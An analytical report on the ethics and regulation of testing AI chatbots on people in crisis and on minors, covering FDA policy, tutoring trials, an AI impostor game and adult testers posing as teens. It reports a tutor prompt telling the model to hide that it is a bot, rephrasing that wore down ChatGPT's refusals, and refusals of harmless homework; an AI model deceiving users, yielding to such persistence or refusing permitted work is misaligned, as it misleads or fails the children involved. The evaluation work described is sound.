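The FDA's rules on consent and review boards apply to a privately funded chatbot trial if the chatbot counts as a medical device. The FDA considers software a digital mental health device if its developer intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. If the device poses a serious risk, the developer must normally also get the FDA's permission for the trial.

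A "wellness" label avoids most of this. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document that replaced a 2019 version in January, sets out the agency's policy for low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. According to Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA's examples of wellness claims include promoting relaxation and managing stress. A claim to help treat an anxiety disorder falls outside the policy.

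The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* describes two kinds of wellness software. Software that only encourages general health, without reference to any disease, is not legally a device. Software that links a healthy lifestyle to a lower risk or impact of certain chronic conditions may be a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce its device requirements. The FDA's policy covers either kind only if it is low-risk.

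A company faces more regulation if it is more honest about why people use its product. For example, if two companies train nearly identical chatbots, the one that says its chatbot treats depression has to run supervised trials and seek authorisation, while the one that says its chatbot helps people "feel less overwhelmed" can test it on depressed customers immediately.

Slingshot AI offers its chatbot, Ash, as a wellness product for stress and relationship problems. The company's psychologist Thomas Hull told the advisory committee that well-designed products of this kind are low-risk, that FDA policy already deals with the main dangers, and that Ash repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose them. Hull has a point about the burden of regulation, since requiring a clinical trial for every app that suggests a breathing exercise would block many harmless products.

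Diana Zuckerman, head of a health research centre, told the committee that the distinction is flawed because vulnerable users can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. This seems right for chatbots that hold open-ended conversations. A breathing app does the same thing whatever its user is feeling, but if a chatbot invites people to discuss their stress, someone who wants to die will eventually use it. The FDA could reasonably decide that such a product is not low-risk, whatever its label. It would have many products to examine, since KFF Health News found about 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store.

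### The FDA's position in 2026

The FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for a mental health condition when its committee met in November 2025. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), an app company's tracker, still showed none among the 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the agency's list in late September 2026. The agency has authorised other software for psychiatric conditions, including EndeavorRx for children with ADHD in 2020, so it does not oppose digital treatment, even for children.

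At the meeting, the FDA asked its committee about a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to depressed adults who were not in therapy. Members thought it could widen access to care. They wanted trials that excluded few people, compared the chatbot with something stronger than a waiting list, began under a clinician's supervision, and counted how often the chatbot missed a dangerous situation. They were much more worried about selling the chatbot without a prescription or letting it diagnose people by itself. The FDA does not have to follow this advice.

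In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and asked for public comments (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of an error would be. A chatbot that counsels suicidal people on its own would be rated very high on both. The Chamber supports the approach but wants it to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. Chatbots labeled as wellness products could then still avoid device regulation. The agency received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

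The FDA is also trying a looser approach. In TEMPO, a pilot programme it announced in December 2025, selected companies can offer digital health devices to patients while they collect the evidence for authorisation. Moen notes that the pilot covers depression and anxiety, among other conditions, and that the devices must be intended for use alongside outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician. The pilot resembles a staged release more than a conventional trial, though the FDA oversees it and clinicians are involved.

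### Whether people in crisis can consent

Distress could undermine consent. A suicidal person may be unable to concentrate on a description of risks, and may agree to anything because they think help depends on it. Koko's crisis study was open to both objections, since participants accepted its terms of service while seeking support.

But many people with severe depression can understand a short explanation and make a choice despite their distress. A rule that ignored their answers would show them little respect and exclude them from research on the treatments they need. Patricia Areán, a psychologist who advised the FDA's committee on trial design, wanted later-stage trials to include people with several conditions, because real patients often have more than one.

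Morris's defence of Koko has some force, because a long consent form could do more harm than the study if it makes even a few suicidal people close the window. Emergency medicine has a similar problem with unconscious patients. Federal rules let review boards approve some research on life-threatening conditions without consent, under strict conditions that include consulting the community beforehand. But that exception would be a poor fit for Koko's study, because people who are typing answers to a chatbot can usually be asked for consent.

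His argument also assumes that the request for consent has to come before the help. Koko could have shown everyone the hotline number first, then asked in two sentences whether they would try a short exercise as part of a study, making clear that they could use the number either way. Fewer people would have taken part, and those who did might have been less desperate than the rest, so the results would have been less representative. But nobody would have lost access to help by refusing. Koko could have asked its regular users for permission at a calmer moment, separately from the terms of service, and reminded them later that they could withdraw.

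Consent would still not be enough for a study in which a chatbot writes its own replies to people at acute risk. Therabot's staff read the conversations in near real time, so a harmful reply could reach a participant before anyone saw it. Koko's volunteers read each draft before sending it, but had no clinical training. A first trial with suicidal adults could have a clinician approve every reply before it goes out. This would be slow and expensive, and would only show how well the chatbot works under supervision, but the researchers would learn how often clinicians had to stop a dangerous reply.

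## AI studies with school pupils under ethics review

The therapy chatbot trials enrolled only adults, but several research teams have tested AI on schoolchildren with an ethics committee's approval. Most of these studies concern tutoring, which is less risky than therapy because a poor explanation of fractions does less harm than a poor reply to a suicidal teenager, and a teacher is usually in the room.

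Google and the company Eedi ran one such trial in May and June 2025. Hundreds of UK secondary schools use Eedi's maths platform. The trial tested LearnLM, a version of the Gemini model that Google had trained further for teaching. The LearnLM Team published the results that December in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025).

### The LearnLM trial

The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools, who used Eedi for an hour a week in maths lessons. Eedi offered help whenever a pupil got the first question of a short unit wrong. The help was a pre-written hint about the misconception behind the answer for 91 randomly chosen pupils, and a chat with a tutor for the other 74. The tutor wrote the messages in some chat sessions, chosen at random, and LearnLM drafted them in the rest.

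A tutor read every message LearnLM drafted before a pupil could see it. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, could send a draft as it was, edit it or replace it, and they had to keep revising until they would have been happy to send the message as their own. They sent 74.4 per cent of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4 per cent counting those in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to delete an emoji. The most common reason for an edit was pace. LearnLM tended to keep questioning pupils who had already understood, and one tutor said a typical child would respond by asking to leave.

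The table shows how often pupils succeeded after each kind of help, adjusted for their earlier performance.

| Outcome | Hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Within a unit, pupils clearly did better with either kind of tutoring than with the hints. On the next unit, pupils did 5.5 percentage points better after a LearnLM session than after a session with a tutor alone, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. If the advantage is real, it is an advantage of a tutor with AI over a tutor without it.

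### What the tutors' check shows, and what it costs

After the trial, tutors reviewed the drafts they had edited or rewritten and found no harmful content and five factual errors. In one, the word for "triangle" appeared in Chinese characters. This is reassuring, but the review would not have caught errors in drafts that tutors sent unchanged.

Even if the tutors missed nothing, 3,617 drafts are too few to rule out rare harm. If something has not happened in *n* independent attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95 per cent confidence), which here is roughly 1 in 1,200 messages. At that rate, a service sending a million messages a week would send more than 800 harmful ones. LearnLM's task was also easy in one respect, because the platform gave it the correct answer and an explanation of the pupil's likely mistake.

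Tutors accounted for nearly all of the service's cost. In a small simulation after the trial, with other tutors playing the pupils, tutors who had LearnLM's drafts could handle about 41 sessions an hour, compared with 35 for those without. This reduced the estimated cost of a session from £1.00 to £0.86, of which computing made up less than half a penny. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to drop the human check, which could cut the cost by more than 99 per cent, but the trial provides no direct evidence about how pupils would fare without it.

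### Who agreed to the tutoring trials

Each pupil in the UK trial gave informed consent. The paper does not mention parents. No UK statute fixes the age at which a child can consent to a study of this kind, so relying on the pupils' consent alone would not necessarily have been irregular. Under Subpart D, a thirteen-year-old's agreement would count only as assent, and a parent would normally have had to give permission too.

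The researchers told pupils beforehand that their tutors might use AI, but not in which sessions. LearnLM's instructions included the line "Do not let students know you are a bot", and one of the sample replies for rude pupils reminded them that they were speaking to a real person. This can fairly be defended because telling pupils which sessions used AI might have changed how they behaved, and a real person approved every message. But the same instructions would be plainly deceptive in a product where no human tutor approved the messages.

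The Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reviewed the protocol. The paper calls this review independent but does not say who sat on the committee. The committee may have been independent of the research team, but it belonged to the company whose product was being tested. Pupils could cancel a tutoring session at any time and get a hint instead.

Google's next trial gave families more say. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial of Guided Learning, a Gemini feature meant to lead pupils through a problem with questions instead of giving them the answer. The trial enrolled 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over in Sierra Leone. Researchers obtained parents' consent and pupils' assent, and the Sierra Leone Ethics and Scientific Review Committee, an outside body, approved the protocol. A monitor at each of the 12 schools collected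 the consent forms and checked that only children whose parents had signed took part.

These pupils worked in pairs and typed directly to Gemini. Their teacher walked around the classroom, but nobody read Gemini's messages before the children did. In the classes that used Gemini, maths scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than in other classes, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most.

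### AI agents that imitate classmates

In *Detecting AI Impostors*, Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) exposed children to an unusual risk, being impersonated by AI. Their team at the University of Texas at San Antonio built a game called DoppelBot, in which three to five middle-school pupils chat under code names with an equal number of AI agents. Each agent poses as one of the players, using that child's name and hobbies and copying their spelling. After every 100 seconds of chat, the players vote on whom to remove as an impostor.

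Twenty-nine pupils tried the game at an after-school event, and the main study took place at a summer camp. On the camp's second day, the children filled in worksheets about their slang and favourite topics to make the imitations more convincing. Their votes were still more accurate than on the first day (86.7 per cent correct, up from 79.3), though chance could explain the improvement. They had started asking questions the agents could not answer, such as what colour the wall was.

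A review board had approved the study. Parents gave consent by email after registering their children, and the children gave assent on site before the game began. Researchers watched for signs of distress during the game, and some children were uneasy. One "got really scared" when an agent started saying "no cap", a slang phrase the group had never used with it. Another was frightened when an agent guessed that the child liked dinosaurs. Many others enjoyed themselves and wanted to play again. Group interviews at the end served as a debriefing, where the children could talk about what had happened and learn about the technology's limits.

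Parental permission alone would not have been enough here. A parent who reads about an educational game can judge whether the data will be safe, but probably can't predict how their child will feel arguing with a copy of themselves in front of friends. The child may not know either until it happens, so a useful assent process would warn children that the AI might guess things nobody told it, and make clear that they can stop at any time. Stopping is harder in a team of three than in a lesson with a maths tutor because it spoils the game for the others, so researchers would do well to ask each child privately whether they want to continue.

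When an AI imitates a child, that child is also involved, and might be happy to play but not to have a machine speak in their name. It would be sensible to ask about playing and being imitated separately.

The study's use of consent had a gap, because some children apparently met the impostors without permission, perhaps as an ordinary camp activity. Schumacher and his colleagues excluded the data of children without parental consent, and replaced the messages of anyone who lacked consent or assent with a tag in the transcripts. The children must have been in the chat to write those messages, so permission seems to have determined only whether the researchers could use their words.

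All the players at least knew there were impostors. If a messaging company tested unannounced AI "friends" in teenagers' group chats, the teenagers could not agree to the test, watch for the AI or make sense of the experience afterwards.

### Teenagers as auditors

Children can also do the testing themselves. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025) invited 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17 to a two-hour workshop, paid them $10 an hour, and asked them to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and the suggestions in its search bar. Breaking a system meant getting a result that they disagreed with or thought was wrong or potentially harmful.

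The teenagers drew on things that an adult tester might not think of. Some tried phrases then popular on TikTok, such as "mango mango", expecting the systems to be out of date. One who crocheted noticed that the stitches in a generated picture were impossible, and another who knew a lot about sharks spotted the wrong species. Others tested how the systems portrayed groups they belonged to. After a 15-minute lesson on bias, the share of inputs about race, gender, occupation and similar topics rose from 11 to 48 per cent, partly because the lesson had used examples of that kind.

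It is harder to say how much adults would have missed, because the study had no adult comparison group. In the DoppelBot study, one child remarked that nobody had said "fam" for about three years, which an adult might well not know. But two researchers who later read the full transcripts, without time pressure, identified the agents more accurately than the children had. Most of the teenage auditors also had some computing experience, and several came through after-school science and technology programmes, so other teenagers might notice different things.

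A review board had approved the workshop, and researchers were in the room throughout. As further precautions, they told participants not to enter personal information or anything unsuitable for school, and recorded the laptop screens without sound. Even so, one girl who typed "why is my" into the search bar was uncomfortable with a suggestion about a wife yelling.

The same precautions limit what teenage auditors can find. If prompts must be suitable for school, pupils cannot test most questions about sex, drugs and self-harm, where a failure would matter most. Teenagers are probably most useful for finding outdated assumptions, bias and misread slang, and for suggesting how their friends might phrase a dangerous request so that adults can test it.

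### The classroom exemption

American researchers can avoid most of these steps if their study counts as ordinary teaching. The Common Rule exempts research in "established or commonly accepted educational settings" that involves "normal educational practices", as quoted by MRDC, the US Army's medical research command. The exemption includes most comparisons of teaching techniques and curricula. The rule doesn't require full board review, parental permission or the child's assent for an exempt study.

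The exemption applies only if the practices are unlikely to harm pupils' opportunity to learn required content or the assessment of their teachers, a condition that the 2018 revision of the rule tightened. HHS's advisory committee on human research noted that whoever decides whether a study is exempt now has new factors to consider. The condition does not cover distress, dependence or loss of privacy, so a chatbot that taught algebra well but encouraged pupils to confide in it late at night could satisfy the wording.

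Much then depends on what is "normal". Fresno State's *Educational Settings Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) defines normal practices as established teaching methods, curriculum content and commonly accepted classroom management techniques. A comparison of two sets of maths hints clearly fits this definition. An AI tutor under a teacher's supervision might fit, and, as with minimal risk, this becomes easier to argue as more schools adopt such tutors. DoppelBot presumably would not fit, even though it ran partly in an after-school programme, because impersonating a child's friends is not an established teaching method.

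The other exemptions are narrower when the subjects are children. According to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, researchers can still use the exemption for educational tests. They can also observe children's public behaviour without review, but only if they take no part in the activity, which would rule out putting their own AI agents into a pupils' chat. A researcher could compare two AI maths tutors under the classroom exemption, but would probably need review to interview the pupils about whether the tutors made them feel lonely.

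### Student privacy and chatbots that schools adopt

When a US school adopts a chatbot, there may be no research involved, and the main federal constraints come from student-privacy law. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally bars schools that receive federal education money from disclosing pupils' records without a parent's written consent. But a school can share records with a contractor doing work its own staff would otherwise do, as long as the school keeps direct control over how the contractor uses them. It can also share records under a written agreement for studies meant to improve teaching. Schools could introduce many AI tutors under one of these exceptions without any parent's consent.

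The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment is closer to a rule about research. A school must get a parent's written consent before requiring pupils to answer a survey that is funded by the Department of Education and covers sensitive subjects, such as mental health, sexual behaviour or family income. For similar surveys with other funding, it must usually notify parents and let them opt out. A questionnaire about loneliness at the end of a chatbot test would trigger the law. A pupil who tells her homework chatbot that she is lonely probably hasn't answered a survey, although the company may learn just as much.

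Neither law requires anyone to check beforehand whether a chatbot is safe for children. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) introduces a set of test questions for chatbots and describes a middle school deployment in which pupils used, and sometimes misused, a chatbot built on a large language model. The researchers drew on the deployment to compile a list of content risks for minors. A review board would want such a list before pupils started using the chatbot, but some kinds of misuse only become apparent once children have the product.

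Published research offers schools limited help in choosing safeguards. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI. For most risks, researchers had only proposed safeguards. They had built few and evaluated fewer, often by measuring technical performance instead of whether children were safer.

Some evaluations of school products undergo lighter ethics review. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week trial of Medly, an AI tutor for the GCSE science exams that pupils in England take at about sixteen. Medly paid for the trial, which had internal and independent academic ethics reviews. Headteachers consented in place of parents, on the grounds that this was low-risk, routine schoolwork and that requiring parents to opt in can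 skew the sample. Pupils with Medly scored about 2.6 marks higher on the 35-mark final test than those who revised as usual, although 31 per cent of the 929 participants did not take it.

A headteacher's consent seems defensible for half an hour of science revision a week. Meyer's argument about A/B tests also applies, since the school could have given Medly to every pupil without asking anybody. But a headteacher can't know which children would rather not take part. The paper describes no step at which pupils could say so, and adding one would have taken little effort. The Sierra Leone trial also shows that researchers can collect parental consent on a large scale, even if they lose some families by doing so.

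### Review and the pace of model updates

Harrison and his colleagues argue mainly that AI products change faster than conventional trials can produce results. They propose running many small randomised trials in sequence and combining the results. LearnLM illustrates the problem. The UK pupils used a version based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but by the time the results appeared, the researchers were advising anyone repeating the trial to use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

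Ethics review was only part of the delay between Google's launch of Guided Learning in August 2025 and the report on its trial. The Sierra Leone committee approved the trial on September 8, according to the registry entry by Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga (2026), *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*. Lessons began four weeks later and ran for nine weeks, and the report came out 23 weeks after they ended. The entry does not give the date the team applied, but unless the committee took many months, analysis and writing delayed the results more than review did.

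On November 18, during the trial, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and pupils used the new model for the last three weeks. The researchers had deliberately kept the normal update schedule, since any school using Gemini would get the same updates. This made the learning results more realistic, but children used a model that had not been released when the committee approved the study. Under the Common Rule, investigators normally need the board's agreement before changing an approved study, unless the change removes an immediate hazard.

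Sending every software update back to an ethics board would make such trials unworkable, but allowing every update without review is risky, as OpenAI found in April 2025 with an update it had expected to be minor. Repeating small trials would not solve this, because each would be far too small to detect a rare harm. A board could approve a trial on the condition that each new model passes a fixed set of safety tests before pupils use it. These tests might take hours or days. The board could also require a new review for any change that removes a protection, such as a tutor who reads each message first.

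## Adults and software posing as minors in chatbot safety tests

Testers can find out how a chatbot answers children without involving any children. They open an account with a child's birth date and type what a child might type. A tester who does this is called a simulated minor, as is a script or AI model that poses as a child. Independent groups use this method to check whether companies keep their promises. In June 2026, WIRED reported that Meta had used it on its competitors on a very large scale.

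### Meta's project "Cannes"

Meta had a contractor, Covalen, test rival companies' chatbots in a project called Cannes. According to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, which summarises WIRED's findings, hundreds of workers created accounts for fictitious under-18s on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters. Nobody told the three companies about the testing, in which workers sent prompts and images and copied the replies into spreadsheets. In one round, which ended in August 2025, they sent more than 45,000 prompts. The project was still active in April 2026.

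WIRED examined a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts, including hundreds about suicide and self-harm, hundreds more about eating disorders, and at least 239 about sex or romance. Others involved drugs, profanity or racial slurs. Many of the prompts were in the voice of a child in crisis, such as a pregnant thirteen-year-old, and some of the images showed pills or knives.

Meta told WIRED that such testing is a "responsible, industry-standard practice" and that it does not train its own models on the results. This defence is partly right, because a company whose chatbot talks to teenagers has good reason to learn how others handle a suicidal user. If a rival's chatbot reliably gets a hard case right, the company knows the problem can be solved. Contractors for Google had also compared its Bard chatbot's answers with ChatGPT's.

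Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, reviewed a sample of the prompts for WIRED and said that a long project using "dummy accounts masquerading as children" was not what people usually mean by industry-standard evaluation. She called it a "governance gray zone" in which safety can become a cover for anticompetitive practices. Outsiders can't easily test her suspicion, because the same spreadsheet could help Meta both protect teenagers and compete. But if the contractors found replies that could endanger a suicidal child, only the chatbot's maker could fix them, and Meta apparently never passed them on. Meta could have reported the worst replies without revealing much about its own plans.

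### Who needs protection when no child takes part

The research rules would probably not have applied to Cannes even at a federally funded university, because the project collected information about chatbots rather than about any people, including the contractors who typed the prompts.

The contractors were nevertheless the people most exposed to harm. Former contractors described the work as alarming, and one said colleagues feared they might be generating or preserving child abuse material. Two lawyers who examined some of the prompts for WIRED thought they did not solicit abuse material or illegal obscenity. The contractors should have had that advice before they started. Another former contractor worried that Meta was taking its rivals' data to improve its own systems.

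Someone who spends weeks writing as a suicidal child has to imagine the child's despair and keep pressing the chatbot even when it responds well. A careful employer would let workers refuse particular topics without losing pay, limit the hours they spend on the worst material and provide counselling. A research volunteer can normally leave a study without penalty, but a contractor who needs the job may not feel able to stop. Covalen did not respond to WIRED's questions.

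Invented crises could also burden staff at the company being tested. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with disturbing ChatGPT messages. To these reviewers, a good impersonation looks like a real child in danger. If reviewers saw just 1 per cent of the 45,000 prompts, they dealt with 450 false emergencies, possibly while real ones waited. There is no evidence that this happened, but testers should plan for it, for example by spreading the prompts out over time.

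### What OpenAI offers parents

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. Parents can link their account to their teenager's, block access at certain hours and receive an alert if the teenager seems to be in serious danger. They cannot read the conversations (TechRepublic, *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*). According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (2026), software looks for signs of danger, and a small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to contact the parents.

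On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, describes it as a set of settings, filters and features for accounts known or suspected to belong to users aged 13 to 17. It is not a separate app or model. The settings and features reduce sensitive content, steer pupils towards a tutoring mode and sometimes suggest a break. OpenAI also extended its alerts to parents to cover eating disorders, and said that the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Teenagers without a linked parent account get the other protections but no alerts, and a teenager can end the link at any time.

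To test the alerts, an outsider has to play both the child and the parent. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026) is an early test of this kind, from the University of Texas at Austin in January 2026, before the teen version existed. Trained testers used an account registered to a child while the researchers watched the linked parent's inbox. Of the seven kinds of risk tested, physical harm, pornography and some health questions produced occasional alerts, while privacy violations, fraud, hate speech and malware produced none.

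The missing alerts are less worrying than they look. OpenAI said at the time that its alerts covered suicide, self-harm and violent activity, so for other topics the test mostly measured what the company had promised rather than whether it kept its promise. Ersoz and his colleagues recommend alerts on more topics, or at least the option to have them. That would somewhat reduce teenagers' privacy, and parents probably shouldn't get an email when a fifteen-year-old asks how malware works.

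The study also tested whether ChatGPT refused harmless questions. It refused some, including anatomy homework and history questions that quoted slurs, and parents did not learn of these refusals. A chatbot that refused everything would do well on a test that counts only dangerous answers.

### The Youth AI Safety Institute's assessment

The Youth AI Safety Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families. The institute's testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before ChatGPT for Teens launched and half after. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how often ChatGPT gave each type of response to those 201 prompts on accounts registered to thirteen-year-olds.

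| ChatGPT's response | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language | 88% | 78% |

The clinicians on the review panel judged much of ChatGPT's advice after the launch to be sound. ChatGPT generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and it consistently refused explicit sexual roleplay. But it was less likely than before to mention a hotline or convey urgency. With 201 prompts, the drop from 77 to 74 per cent could easily be chance, while the drop in hotline mentions is harder to attribute to chance. The institute acknowledges that it could not attribute either change to the teen version, because OpenAI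 may have changed the underlying model between July and September.

The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The rating depends heavily on the institute's own threshold. For each of the most severe harms, a chatbot must provide a crisis resource in at least 95 per cent of the cases that warrant one. For suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT did so in 88 per cent of cases both before and after the launch. A threshold that high seems reasonable for suicide, but a parent who reads only the rating might not realise that much of the advice was good.

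For a separate test of the alerts, the institute created more than a dozen free accounts with no history, each linked to a parent account. Testers played four teenagers with detailed backstories, all in an explicit crisis involving suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent account received an alert. Two other accounts, on which testers had entered crisis prompts for weeks, produced two alerts each. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on the severity of any one conversation.

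OpenAI objected that a link between two accounts takes about three hours to become active. The institute found that some of its links had been older than that and some newer, and stood by its interpretation. It did not say how many of each there were. If twelve accounts had active links and none produced an alert, the chance of an alert could still be as high as about 22 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence, treating the accounts as independent). If only four had active links, it could be as high as 53 per cent.

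The objection weakens the institute's evidence, but it also reveals a fault in the product. OpenAI updated its help pages to mention the three-hour requirement only after the institute showed it a draft. Until then, a parent who linked the accounts the evening they became worried had no way of knowing that the alerts were not yet working. TechRepublic reports that an outside group, the Family Online Safety Institute, had already found weaknesses in the earlier parental controls, including delayed enforcement, using a simulated teen account in November 2025.

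The testers also encountered a live product test during an escalating conversation about symptoms of psychosis. ChatGPT interrupted to say the user was giving feedback on "a new version of ChatGPT" and asked which of two responses they preferred. This suggests that in 2026 OpenAI was comparing versions on accounts it treated as belonging to teenagers, and that signs of a crisis did not prevent requests for feedback. The institute recommended that such requests never interrupt a crisis conversation.

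### The test with four linked accounts

The best-known figures from the autumn of 2026 come from a separate test by the Center for Countering Digital Harm. Some reports, such as Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026), use its former name, the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, which it dropped that year. The center tested ChatGPT from October 13 to 16, after the institute had finished its own testing.

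Testers posing as thirteen-year-olds registered four free chatbot accounts, one each in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Canada. They linked each to a parent account and waited at least a day before asking the same 30 questions from every account, ten each on eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm. They judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, or 41 per cent. They then spent up to 20 more minutes rephrasing each of the other 71 requests, and by the end 98 of the 120 attempts had produced a harmful answer.

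This is hard to reconcile with the institute's finding that ChatGPT generally did not facilitate harm. The two groups asked different questions and counted harmful answers differently. The center classed an answer as harmful if it contained information that could enable dangerous behaviour or presented such behaviour as normal, even if the answer also included warnings and a hotline number. That is defensible, since a warning does not remove the information it accompanies, but it means the 41 per cent figure includes answers that a clinician might consider mixed.

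The 82 per cent instead measures how often a persistent user eventually gets a harmful answer. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one rephrased request in ten, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one. The figure is relevant to a determined teenager, but as Brinsa points out, neither percentage describes how often an ordinary teenager gets a bad answer. The 120 answers also came from only 30 different questions, so they provide less evidence than answers to 120 different questions would.

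In an earlier test in 2025, the center classed more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. The drop to 41 per cent can't show that ChatGPT improved unless both tests used the same questions and scoring. OpenAI said it was reviewing the new findings and complained that the center does not apply its method consistently across AI products.

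The center is also not neutral. It says its research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). This is a good reason for someone else to check the questions and answers, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

Its results on alerts give some support to OpenAI in its dispute with the institute, which OpenAI says had not waited long enough. The British and Irish parent accounts each received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. These accounts had been linked for at least a day but did not have weeks of troubled history, so such a history cannot be necessary for an alert, unless OpenAI changed its system in early October.

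However, the American and Canadian parents received no alerts, even though their simulated children had asked the same questions. The researchers kept checking for at least five days, so a three-hour delay cannot explain this. None of the four parents received an alert about eating disorders, a category OpenAI had added in September. Outsiders cannot tell whether the software missed these conversations or a reviewer decided against an alert. With one account per country, the test also cannot show whether the country made a difference.

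### How closely simulated minors resemble real ones

Adults who pose as children may not write like them, and may leave out the slang and interests that the teenage auditors brought to their workshop. Software can produce far more conversations than human testers, but someone has to show that it imitates children well enough.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) introduced ChildSafe, a benchmark in which AI models play children aged 6–8, 9–11, 12–14 and 15–17. The researchers set limits on vocabulary and message length for each age group and made the younger children less predictable. The simulated children held short conversations with four chatbots, in which they discussed schoolwork, social life or entertainment, asked for information, or tested boundaries. Another AI model scored the chatbots' replies from 0 to 1 on nine aspects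 of safety, including privacy and emotional safety.

To check the imitation, the researchers compared it with CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of real children's speech. For ages 6 to 8, the average utterance length was 4.2 in the simulation and 4.1 in the transcripts. For ages 15 to 17, the figures were 9.8 and 10.1. Vocabulary variety and grammatical complexity were also close, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

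That support is limited, because a test can miss a real difference when the sample is small. Sentences of the right length can also express thoughts that no seven-year-old would have, and the transcripts record speech, whereas most chatbot conversations are typed. Murali and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only "plausibility, not fidelity". They argue that a chatbot that fails with plausible imitations of children is a concern even if the imitations are imperfect. Such a failure does show that some simple, trusting messages get bad replies, but a good score does not prove that real children would get good ones.

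The chatbots scored lowest with the youngest simulated children (0.715) and highest with those aged 9 to 11 (0.797). The paper reports this difference as an 11.5 per cent drop, but it is 10.3 per cent. It also gives the sample size as 300 conversations in one place and 1,200 in others. All four chatbots did well on educational value and much worse on "boundary respect", which includes keeping an appropriate emotional distance. The models are from 2025, so the ranking is out of date, but a company could run the same test on a new model before any child used it.

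The Texas team's parental-controls study used an AI model to write its starting prompts, and acknowledges that they were not checked against real children's language or with specialists in child development. Real children misspell words, repeat themselves and wander off the subject, and a filter trained on tidy sentences might miss a crisis described that way. The MinorBench questions have a firmer basis because they draw on a list of risks that reflects what pupils actually did. But a fixed list of questions cannot adapt when a conversation changes direction, and it goes out of date as quickly as slang.

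Impersonation causes a particular problem in tests of age detection. OpenAI estimates users' ages partly from when they are active and what they discuss. For a week, the institute's testers used accounts registered to nineteen-year-olds, talked about middle school and said they were thirteen. ChatGPT acknowledged this age in its replies but never switched on the teen protections. 송 (2026) reports in *오픈AI 청소년용 챗GPT, 성적 역할극은 막았지만 부모 알림은 거의 울리지 않았다* that OpenAI answered that a week is too short to be confident and that it needs more signals. The testers were adults, so software that classified them as adults was right. Measuring how often the software misses real thirteen-year-olds would require records from real thirteen-year-olds, used with consent. Still, when a user plainly says they are thirteen, the cautious response would be to apply the protections first and verify the age later.

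The results also depend on who judges the answers. The center's own researchers decided which answers were harmful, the institute used psychiatrists and other child-health experts, and the two Texas studies relied mainly on AI models. Ersoz and his colleagues had people review every answer that their AI judge had flagged and a tenth of those it had passed. The institute had at least three experts review the quality of the responses to each prompt, but did not calculate how often they agreed. If experts often disagree about whether an answer is safe, a difference of a few percentage points between two chatbots is weak evidence that one is safer.

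### What a simulated minor cannot show

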